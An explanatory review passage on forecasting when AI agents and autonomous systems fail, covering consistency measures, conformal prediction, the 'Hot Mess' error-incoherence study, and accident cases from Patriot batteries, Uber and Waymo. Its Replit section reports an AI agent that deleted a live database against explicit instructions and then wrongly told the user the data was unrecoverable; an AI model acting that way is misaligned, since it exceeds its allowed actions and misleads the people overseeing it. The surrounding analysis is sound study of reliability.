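The five attempts allowed the researchers to measure whether an agent gets the same result each time. If it succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

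(2p − 1)²

Consistency on a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents can both succeed on 60% of attempts but differ in consistency. If one always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its consistency is 1. If the other has a 60% chance of success on every task, its consistency is 0.04. Only the first agent's users can learn which tasks not to give it.

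Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. The researchers set the models' deliberate randomness to zero where they could, so much of the variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers.

The wording of a request also affected how well agents performed. Most agents coped well when the researchers gave each call to a software tool a 20% chance of failing, but many did worse when a request was rewritten with typos, abbreviations or a different word order, even though its meaning stayed the same. A user trying to predict whether an agent will succeed is unlikely to consider small differences in wording, such as "Friday AM" instead of "Friday morning".

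#### Limits of the study and an objection

The study covers two sets of tasks and tests each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Another scaffold might give different results. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly subjective and that another language model judged the safety of the agents' actions. They also note that setting the randomness to zero may make the agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

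The timing of the confidence ratings also limits their use. A rating given after the task can help staff decide which answers to check, but it comes too late to stop an agent from refunding the wrong customer.

A more basic objection is that such measures will become redundant as models improve. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for perfect agents, but say current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder tasks as models improve. Until agents are perfect, two with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how easily people can work around their failures. This reply is convincing for consistency and discrimination, which can differ widely at any accuracy below 100%. It is weaker for the Brier score, because much of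 that score follows from accuracy.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

Engineers can turn a model's confidence scores into a guaranteed error rate using a method called conformal prediction. The model gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and the set contains the right answer with a probability that the engineers choose. Suppose a delivery robot's vision model has to name the obstacle ahead, and its makers want the set to include the right name 90% of the time. They can proceed as follows:

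1. Take 99 labelled pictures that the model has not trained on. For each one, calculate a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
2. Sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as a threshold.
3. For a new picture, calculate the score that each possible label would have if it were correct, and include every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99, its correct label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct label. This holds for any model, although a bad one will produce long, unhelpful sets.

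It does require that the order of the pictures carries no information, a condition called exchangeability. Pan and colleagues warn that streaming data can violate this condition, because each reading may depend on earlier ones. A robot's camera produces such a stream.

Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over all pictures. Suppose snow covers the kerb in 5% of them and the sets are always wrong on those. If the sets are right on 94.7% of the other pictures, the overall figure is still 90%, so the guarantee can hold without protecting a pedestrian on a snowy street.

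In *The Limits of Distribution-free Conditional Predictive Inference*, Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani (2021) examined whether a better guarantee was possible. They considered methods that predict an interval for a number, such as a braking distance. When inputs vary continuously, the same input practically never occurs twice, so past data contain no direct evidence about a method's errors on any particular input. Statisticians had already shown that if a method guaranteed, with no assumptions about the data, that its intervals would contain the true value at least 90% of the time for every input, those intervals would have infinite average length.

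Barber and her colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, that the intervals are right at least 90% of the time for every group of inputs that makes up at least 1% of the total. A simple way to achieve this is to make the intervals wide enough to be right 99.9% of the time overall. Even if all the errors fall in a single 1% group, that group's error rate is then at most 10%. Barber and her colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no method can do substantially better.

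Engineers can get much narrower intervals if they name the groups in advance. For example, they could collect separate sets of snowy and snow-free pictures and set a threshold for each. The 90% would then apply in snow as well, but only if the engineers had thought of snow beforehand and gathered enough pictures of it.

### Six cars with the same success rate

Whether a failure can be foreseen also depends on what the forecaster can measure and calculate. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F, all with an average performance of 62.5%. They differ in how their failures are spread over roads that are more or less winding and more or less foggy.

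Car A's results depend almost entirely on how winding the road is. If w measures the bends, a simple logistic curve can predict its success well:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(w − w₀)))

w₀ is the amount of winding at which the car has even odds, and k sets how sharply the odds fall as winding increases. A similar curve works for car B, using fog. Predicting cars C and D requires both measurements. For cars E and F, curves like these don't work well, and there may be no pattern to find.

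The formal definition of unpredictability follows from this example. Let 𝓕 be a family of possible forecasters, limited by a budget of data, computing power or time. Let p̂ be one forecaster in the family, v the actual result, and S a scoring rule such as the squared error in the Brier score. The unpredictability of the system is the lowest average score that any forecaster in the family can achieve:

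Q = min E[S(p̂, v)], over all p̂ in 𝓕

By this definition, car B is highly predictable to a company that can measure fog and much less predictable to a passenger who has only a road map.

Some unpredictability remains whatever the budget. If a system has a 70% chance of success and nothing measurable separates its good runs from its bad ones, the best possible forecast is 70% every time, with an average squared error of 0.21. Low unpredictability is also not enough to make a system good, since a car that crashes on every trip has an unpredictability of zero. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes a trade-off between performance and predictability, rather than minimising Q alone. It also proposes using each system only within its "validity envelope", the conditions in which a forecaster can predict good performance with little error.

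For car A, that might mean fairly straight roads. Its owner could send it out on those every day, although it fails on many others. Car F performs equally well on average, but its owner has no way to select the safe trips. The example assumes that someone has already realised that bends and fog are the things to measure, which is difficult in practice.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

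Car F's failures could be hard to predict because nobody has found the pattern, or because the car would do something different if it drove the same road again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a research programme run by Anthropic, measured how much of language models' error is of the second sort. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

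error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains when the answers are averaged. Variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. The researchers call variance divided by total error the "error-incoherence".

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. One model always picks C. Another picks A 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. Write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and measure error by squared differences. The first model's error is 2, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second model's average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which gives

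bias² = 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48

Its total error is 1.2, so its variance is 0.72 and its error-incoherence is 60%.

The two models call for different precautions. Someone who has seen the first model fail on this question can predict that it will fail on it again. The second model's next answer is unpredictable, but anyone who runs it several times will see the answers disagree, and can treat this as a warning without knowing which answer is right. Running the first model repeatedly gives no such warning, because its 30 answers would be identical whether they were right or wrong.

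#### What made errors more erratic

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. Variance accounted for a substantially larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same.

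An unusually long attempt is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is wrong, but it indicates that if the answer is wrong, another attempt may well go wrong in a different way.

The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of both kinds. As the models grew, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions, but on the hardest questions its share stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues call the rise noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, as if they had learned the goal sooner than how to pursue it reliably.

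When the researchers averaged the answers from E separate attempts by o4-mini, bias did not change but variance fell in proportion to 1/E, so 32 attempts reduced it to about a thirty-second of its original size. Averaging is practical for exam questions, but a robot cannot average 32 attempts at crossing the same road. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about actions in the world, which often can't be undone.

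#### Disputes over the result

The paper concludes that advanced AI systems may cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal. An online critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, rejects this conclusion. It points out that in another model family, Gemma 3, the share of error due to variance fell as models got larger on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. It also objects to measuring incoherence as a share of error, because a model with almost no bias and very little variance would count as highly incoherent while hardly ever making a mistake.

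Both objections are sound. A high share of variance means that a model's remaining errors are erratic, not that the model is erratic in general. A reply on the paper's behalf in the comments acknowledged that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. The current version of the paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence" instead of the original "incoherence".

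*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the finding on reasoning length. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can do so for several. The pattern might therefore reflect the questions more than the models. This matters for theories of how models work, but less for anticipating failures, because a correlation can help predict them whatever its cause.

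The measure also doesn't describe the failures themselves. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. All the bias figures come from tasks with a known right answer. Hägele and colleagues expect that bias would come to dominate if developers trained capable models towards a badly chosen goal, which their experiments did not test.

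### What people expect machines to get wrong

People who use a system every day may learn where it fails. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy*, using an online game set in a factory. For each object on an assembly line, players could accept a program's recommendation or do the work themselves. The researchers could make the program fail on, for example, objects with a particular combination of shape and colour.

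Players did better when the mistakes followed a simple rule than when the rule was complicated, and better when the program failed every time the rule applied than when it failed only some of the time. A robot that always fails in heavy rain differs in the same way from one that fails occasionally in any weather.

What users have learned about a system can also go out of date when the system is updated. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, also from 2019, Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate version of a program could make the team of person and program perform worse, because the update introduced mistakes in situations where users had learned to trust the old version. A robot whose failure rate falls from 2% to 1% may therefore cause more accidents for a while, if the remaining failures occur in situations that the old version handled correctly.

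The researchers designed the mistakes in these experiments, and some of the mistakes followed rules that a person could discover. Lexin Zhou and colleagues studied the mistakes of real language models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They tested several generations of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information, and asked people how difficult they found the questions.

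People were right to expect more failures on questions they considered harder, but there was no level of difficulty at which they could safely assume the models would make no mistakes. Larger and more heavily trained models improved mostly on hard questions and still failed on some easy ones. They also answered many questions that earlier models had avoided, and often got them wrong.

Zhou and colleagues found that people checking answers often accepted wrong ones as correct. The example of agents A and B assumed that staff would catch every failure they looked at. If they overlooked 30% of those failures, agent B would leave 30 failures instead of none, and agent A would leave about 45. Good discrimination would still help, but much less than in the original example. The models in the *Nature* study date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The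 finding about human checkers doesn't depend on the models' age in the same way, although more fluent answers might make mistakes harder to spot.

Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form such expectations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected nearly 19,000 examples, using questions from 79 tasks, in which people saw a respondent's answer to one question and judged how likely the same respondent was to answer another correctly.

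Such judgements about people are reasonably accurate, because a person's abilities tend to go together. Someone who can solve a calculus problem can nearly always add two numbers. Language models don't follow this pattern as closely. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people would have chosen to give them. Seeing a model succeed at something impressive led people to trust it with questions it then got wrong.

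The experiments are fairly consistent with each other. Players in Bansal's game saw the program's results repeatedly and could replace their first guesses with a rule. The people in Vafa's study had seen only one or a few answers, so they had to rely on what they knew about human abilities. New users of an AI system are usually in the same position as the people in Vafa's study, and so are experienced users who give it an unfamiliar task.

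### Predicting success task by task

A separate program can learn to predict failures from far more results than any user will see. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a team that wants to reformat large amounts of data with language models. For each item, a predictor estimates whether each model would get it right. The team uses the cheapest model that is likely to succeed, or no model if none is. The predictor only has to judge whether a model's answer will be correct, without working out the answer itself, and it can use information that the model lacks. For instance, if more powerful models fail on similar items, a weaker one probably will too.

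Zhou and other colleagues (2025) generalized this approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They defined 18 scales for what a task demands, including kinds of reasoning, attention and knowledge. A language model then rated the questions from 20 existing benchmarks on each scale, using written descriptions of the levels. A question about an obscure chemical reaction might rate high on scientific knowledge and low on social understanding.

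Each of the 15 language models tested on these questions succeeded less often as the demands rose. Their success curves are similar to the one for car A, with a demand scale in place of the bends in the road. The researchers then trained predictors to estimate whether a given model would answer a question correctly, using only the question's 18 ratings. These did better than predictors based on the question's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks missing from their training data. The improvement on new tasks is the most valuable part of the result, because users will always bring tasks that no benchmark contains.

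The ratings also make the forecasts easier to understand because they show the reason for a predicted failure, which a probability such as 40% does not. If the forecast is that a model will fail because a question demands a high level of numerical reasoning, a user can break the question into simpler steps or choose a different model.

*PredictaBoard*, a benchmark that Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues published in 2025, scores a language model paired with a predictor of its errors. It measures how many questions the pair can accept while keeping the error rate on them below a chosen limit. By this measure, a less accurate model with a good predictor can beat a more accurate model whose mistakes are hard to predict, as agent B beat agent A.

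Most of this work concerns questions with short, checkable answers. When an agent spends an hour working with a web page, a spreadsheet and an airline's booking system, nobody can fully rate the task's demands in advance, because some depend on what the agent finds along the way. Predictors also need results from the model whose failures they predict, and a new version of that model may fail on different tasks.

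Low consistency also limits how well individual failures can be predicted. If an agent succeeds in half of its attempts at a task, the best forecast from the task alone is a 50% chance of success, with an average squared error of 0.25. Improving on that requires information from the attempt itself, such as an error message or a customer's complaint, and by then the agent may already have acted.

None of these forecasts predicts how an agent will fail. A predictor that gives an agent a 30% chance of failing to change a booking doesn't distinguish between giving up and cancelling the flight. Past failures can provide some of this information. When Rabanser and colleagues looked for broken rules on τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common type for all the models. An airline that uses such an agent can therefore expect some failures to involve money, even if it can't predict which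 customers they will affect.

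## Cases in which autonomous systems failed in unexpected ways

Records of past failures can indicate what form later ones will take, and accident investigations are the most detailed of these records. The same questions apply to each accident: how good the system's record was, which mechanism produced the failure, whether anyone could have known how often, when or in what form it would occur, and what changed afterwards. The third question matters most for Holland Michel's claim that autonomous systems fail in unforeseeable ways. If engineers knew about a failure mode and neglected it, the accident is evidence of poor management and does not support his claim.

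Famous accidents can show that a failure mechanism exists, but not how common it is, because they are a biased sample. Suppose 1,000 robots fail in a year, 990 of them in familiar ways and 10 in bizarre ways. If newspapers report 1% of the familiar failures and half of the bizarre ones, readers will hear about roughly 10 familiar failures and 5 bizarre ones. They might conclude that a third of all failures are bizarre, when the true share is 1%.

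### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire with very little human involvement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

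The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit the Tornado's flight path. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

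Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that to control an autonomous system effectively, its operators must be able to predict where it will fail, so that they can keep it out of those situations, and correct it when it does fail. The Patriot crew could refuse to fire, but they had very little time and little information except what the system gave them.

The Patriot's failure rate depends on what is counted. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently successfully each time. It also noted that about 60 batteries were in place while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two mistaken engagements in two million observations would be a failure rate of one in a million. But if the batteries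 engaged only nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, 2 of their 11 targets (18%) were friendly.

The Patriot shootings resulted largely from a known problem that had been neglected, although nobody could have predicted which aircraft a Patriot would hit or on which day. The Board noted that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army, later wrote that tests had revealed misclassified targets long before the war. The Board recommended better identification, better communication between air-defence units and more human control over the system's major actions.

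### Uber's test car in 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would move into the car's path.

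The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency manoeuvre because they were worried about false alarms. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone.

Uber's earlier record gave little warning of the crash that killed Herzberg. Its cars had driven roughly two million miles by the end of 2017 without killing anyone, but by the rule of three, that is compatible with a death rate of up to 150 per 100 million miles, more than 100 times the human rate. In the 18 months before the crash, the test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Anyone forecasting from these incidents would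 have expected the next crash to be a minor one in which another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind.

The failure was still foreseeable. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, and psychologists had long known that people who supervise a machine that rarely fails stop paying attention. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of drivers. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, the delay removed and the factory-fitted braking left on.

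### The kinds of crash in California

Mary Cummings has used crash reports from self-driving cars to draw lessons for weapons, because armed forces seldom disclose how their own systems fail. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) sorts the crashes reported in California in 2023 into four kinds.

| Kind of crash | Share |
|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car brakes for something that isn't there, and another vehicle hits it from behind | 50% |
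| Poor response to someone else's unexpected action | 33% |
| Missed detection, such as hitting a pole or a gate | 10% |
| Bad plan despite correct detection | 7% |

Cummings writes that designers had anticipated only the last two kinds, and that the others emerged when the cars went into service. If so, 83% of the crashes came from kinds of failure that nobody had planned for, which would strongly support Holland Michel.

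Uber added its one-second delay because its engineers already knew that false alarms could make a car brake for no reason. Cummings also acknowledges that researchers have long known about false detections, but they didn't know what triggered them or how to prevent them. Some evidence suggests that shadows can be a cause, and low sun may be another. Rear-end collisions are only possible examples of this failure, because the car that was hit may have braked for a real hazard.

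The second category is better evidence for wide failure modes, because "unexpected actions by others" may cover hundreds of situations that each need a different repair. Cummings's main example is an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, and she ended up underneath it, where none of its sensors could detect her. It then moved to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

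Few testers would have thought of this exact sequence, but they could have thought of the simpler rule that a car should not move after hitting a person until someone has checked where the person is. Whether the failure was foreseeable therefore depends on how detailed a forecast needs to be.

Cummings concludes that simulation alone will miss such failures in weapons, and she recommends that countries build physical test ranges. She also warns that self-driving cars depend on remote human helpers, whereas weapons may move too fast for anyone to help. Physical tests would probably reveal failures that simulations miss, but the rule of three also applies to them.

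### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the largest published record of driverless operation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's own figures. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for where its cars drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
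|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Although three is a small count, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95% range for a count of three extends only to about 8.8.

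Waymo did this analysis itself, although it bases its methods on peer-reviewed papers and lets anyone download the data. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. The comparison excludes freeways, and the cities it covers have little snow. Waymo doesn't give a separate figure for deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Their mileage is now close to the minimum of 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure applies only if nobody dies.

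Waymo's figures also help to interpret Cummings's, because they show that a large share of rear-end crashes does not by itself imply a high rate. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against an expected 169 for human drivers. Rear-end crashes made up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% for human drivers, because other kinds of crash had fallen even more. The high share is therefore not enough to show that Waymo's cars brake dangerously often. Cummings's data covered several companies and included minor crashes, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

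An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. The number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road.

### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past such buses. The company explained the cause to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

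Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. The feature had not caused this before the update. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. By 17 November they had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. Authorities had issued 12 citations for this, but no collisions had resulted.

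Hidden interactions between parts, like this one, make failures hard to foresee. However, stopped school buses are common, and every learner driver has to know about them. Testing each new release with enough simulated school buses could have revealed the problem even if engineers had not predicted the interaction. The recall report does not describe the tests that the release had passed.

It also doesn't give the number of stopped buses the cars encountered. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so a few dozen violations are rare per mile. But the risk to children crossing the road depends on the rate of violations per stopped bus, which may have been high.

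The violations continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past. This preliminary account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

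The failures in September and January were different failure modes, even though they would look the same to a parent, because one repair would not have prevented both. No change to the priority-vehicle feature would have stopped the assistant from giving the wrong answer. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

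### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. However, they sent so many requests that a backlog developed, and cars waiting for answers added to the traffic jams.

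The cars coped well at first and ran into trouble in the evening, as a Waymo manager explained at a public hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco. A simple queueing model shows how this can happen suddenly. If requests arrive at random at a rate of a per minute and the assistants can answer s per minute, the average time until an answer is

W = 1/(s − a)

Suppose the assistants can answer 10 requests a minute from cars. At 5 requests a minute, a car waits 12 seconds on average. At 9 a minute it waits one minute, and at 9.9 it waits 10 minutes. Above 10, the queue grows for as long as requests keep coming at that rate. These delays can grow even if the cars' behavior at each junction doesn't change. A test of one car at one dark traffic light would not reveal the problem, and neither would a small power cut. Waymo says its procedure had worked in smaller power cuts.

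The backlog also affected emergency services. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco reported three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Some of the stopped cars blocked one another. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, suggested that such a jam may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent.

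Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalling of Waymo's cars during a power cut looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. On that view, the failure was foreseeable, because a company can anticipate a large power cut without knowing its date, and it knows how many cars and assistants it has. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out, and it has promised better emergency procedures.

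The crash comparison includes none of this unless a stopped car is involved in a crash. It also excludes cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

### Closed lanes and flooded roads

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones in Phoenix on six occasions. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving.

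In November, three more Waymo cars entered a closed section of freeway near Burlingame, California. On 11 November, the state barred Waymo from its freeways, noting that the earlier corrections had not kept these cars out, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo was still working on a remedy.

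By then, everyone involved knew that closed freeway lanes were a weakness. The November failures therefore show that engineers may be unable to remove a failure they can foresee. "Entering a construction zone" may also cover many failure modes, so that fixing some leaves others in place. Similarly, a retrained adversary beat KataGo's networks after its developers had repaired them.

On 20 April 2026, on a road with a 40 mph limit, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but still drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Cummings points out that lidar, which measures distance with lasers, can't measure the depth of water, but the fault here was in how the car responded to water it had detected. Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding,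 which it could do before correcting the software.

One of the November recalls concerned a collision at a junction where a Waymo car was following a police officer's signals. Something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer before the collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A designer might plan for officers who direct traffic and for people who disappear behind a van, but not for both at once. Of all Waymo's published failures, this one fits Holland Michel's description best. The company completed an update for it on 6 November.

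### A deleted database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, whose service lets people create programs by describing what they want. Although he had told the agent not to make any more changes, it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't recover the data, but he later restored it.

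The agent also produced an explanation of why it had run the command. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model generates such an explanation in the same way as any other text. The damage was possible because the agent had permission to change the live database and the only safeguard was a written instruction.

Lemkin could not have known when the agent would ignore him, but this kind of failure was foreseeable. Human programmers also delete live databases by accident, which is why many companies make them work on a separate copy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the service would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised easier recovery and a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them.

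The failure rate for accidents of this kind is unknown. This case became public because Lemkin posted about it as it happened, but a user who loses a practice project has little reason to tell anyone. One incident can't show how reliable the agent is unless we also know how many sessions were run and how many deletions went unreported. Separating the databases helps however reliable the agent is, because an agent that runs the same command will then destroy only a copy.

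## How engineers restrict the ways a system can fail

After its agent deleted Lemkin's database, Replit separated test data from live data. This limited what an agent could destroy if it ignored instructions, but didn't make it more likely to follow them. Safety engineers often take this approach when they can't list everything that might go wrong. They design the system so that most failures have the same harmless result, even if it then fails more often.

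Suppose a delivery robot does something dangerous on 1 trip in 10,000, in thousands of different ways. Its makers add a monitor that stops the robot when something looks wrong. The monitor catches 95% of the dangerous failures, but it also stops the robot needlessly on 1 trip in 1,000. If every unplanned stop counts as a failure, the robot now fails on about 11 trips in 10,000, eleven times as often as before. But dangerous failures are 20 times rarer, and more than 99% of all failures are now stops, which the company can prepare for by keeping a van ready.

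A design is fail-safe if its failures lead to a state that does no harm. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs control the signals. If the programs disagree, the signals turn red. Most safety engineering leaves the complex part of a system unchanged and builds safeguards around it, though Schwarzer and Niekum tried to make failures easier to forecast by retraining the model.

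### Machines that halt and machines that may do anything

In distributed computing, several machines work together on one task, and computer scientists have calculated how much extra hardware a system needs when its machines can fail in more ways. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a fail-stop failure, a machine halts and the others can detect this. In a Byzantine failure, a machine may do anything, including sending different information to different machines. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals trying to agree on a plan by messenger when some of them are traitors.

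Suppose a system has to keep working when up to f of its machines are faulty. If faulty machines only halt, f + 1 machines are enough, because at least one is still running and its output is correct. If faulty machines can do anything, the system can take a majority vote among 2f + 1 machines, because at least f + 1 of them work and will outvote the rest.

The vote works only if all the working machines received the same input. Lamport and colleagues proved that if messages carry no signatures, agreeing on an input takes at least 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f failures. An example with a sensor and two computers shows why three machines can't cope with one failure. The sensor sends "stop" or "go" to each computer, and each computer forwards what it received to the other.

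Suppose computer 1 receives "stop" from the sensor, but computer 2 reports having received "go". Either computer 2 is faulty, or the sensor is faulty and sent two different signals. Computer 1 can't distinguish these cases, so it must follow the sensor in case the sensor is working, and it stops. For the same reason, computer 2 must go whenever the sensor sends it "go". If the sensor is the faulty machine, computer 1 therefore stops while computer 2 goes, even though both computers are working.

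Adding a third computer lets the working computers agree on a sensor reading even if either one computer or the sensor is faulty. Each computer sends the value it received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values. If one computer is faulty, the other two still have two correct values out of three. If the sensor is faulty, all three computers have the same three values, so they make the same choice.

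The result extends to larger numbers of machines. If 3f machines could cope with f failures, three machines could each simulate f of them. One faulty machine would then cause at most f simulated failures, so three machines could cope with one failure, which is impossible.

The proof that 3f + 1 machines are enough assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that machines can detect a missing message. If machines can also add signatures that others can't forge, the two computers can compare the sensor's signed "stop" with its signed "go" and see that the sensor is faulty. Lamport and colleagues showed that signatures make agreement possible with any number of faulty machines, although a vote on the output still needs most of the machines to be working.

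Even when machines fail only by halting, a system can need more than f + 1 copies to tolerate f failures. Krishnamurthy points out in the lecture *Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that it is hard to tell a crashed machine from a broken network. Two groups of machines that lose contact might each assume the other has crashed and carry on separately. Paxos and Raft, two standard methods for keeping copies of data consistent, avoid this by requiring a majority. They need 2f + 1 machines, according to Canini's lecture of the same name.

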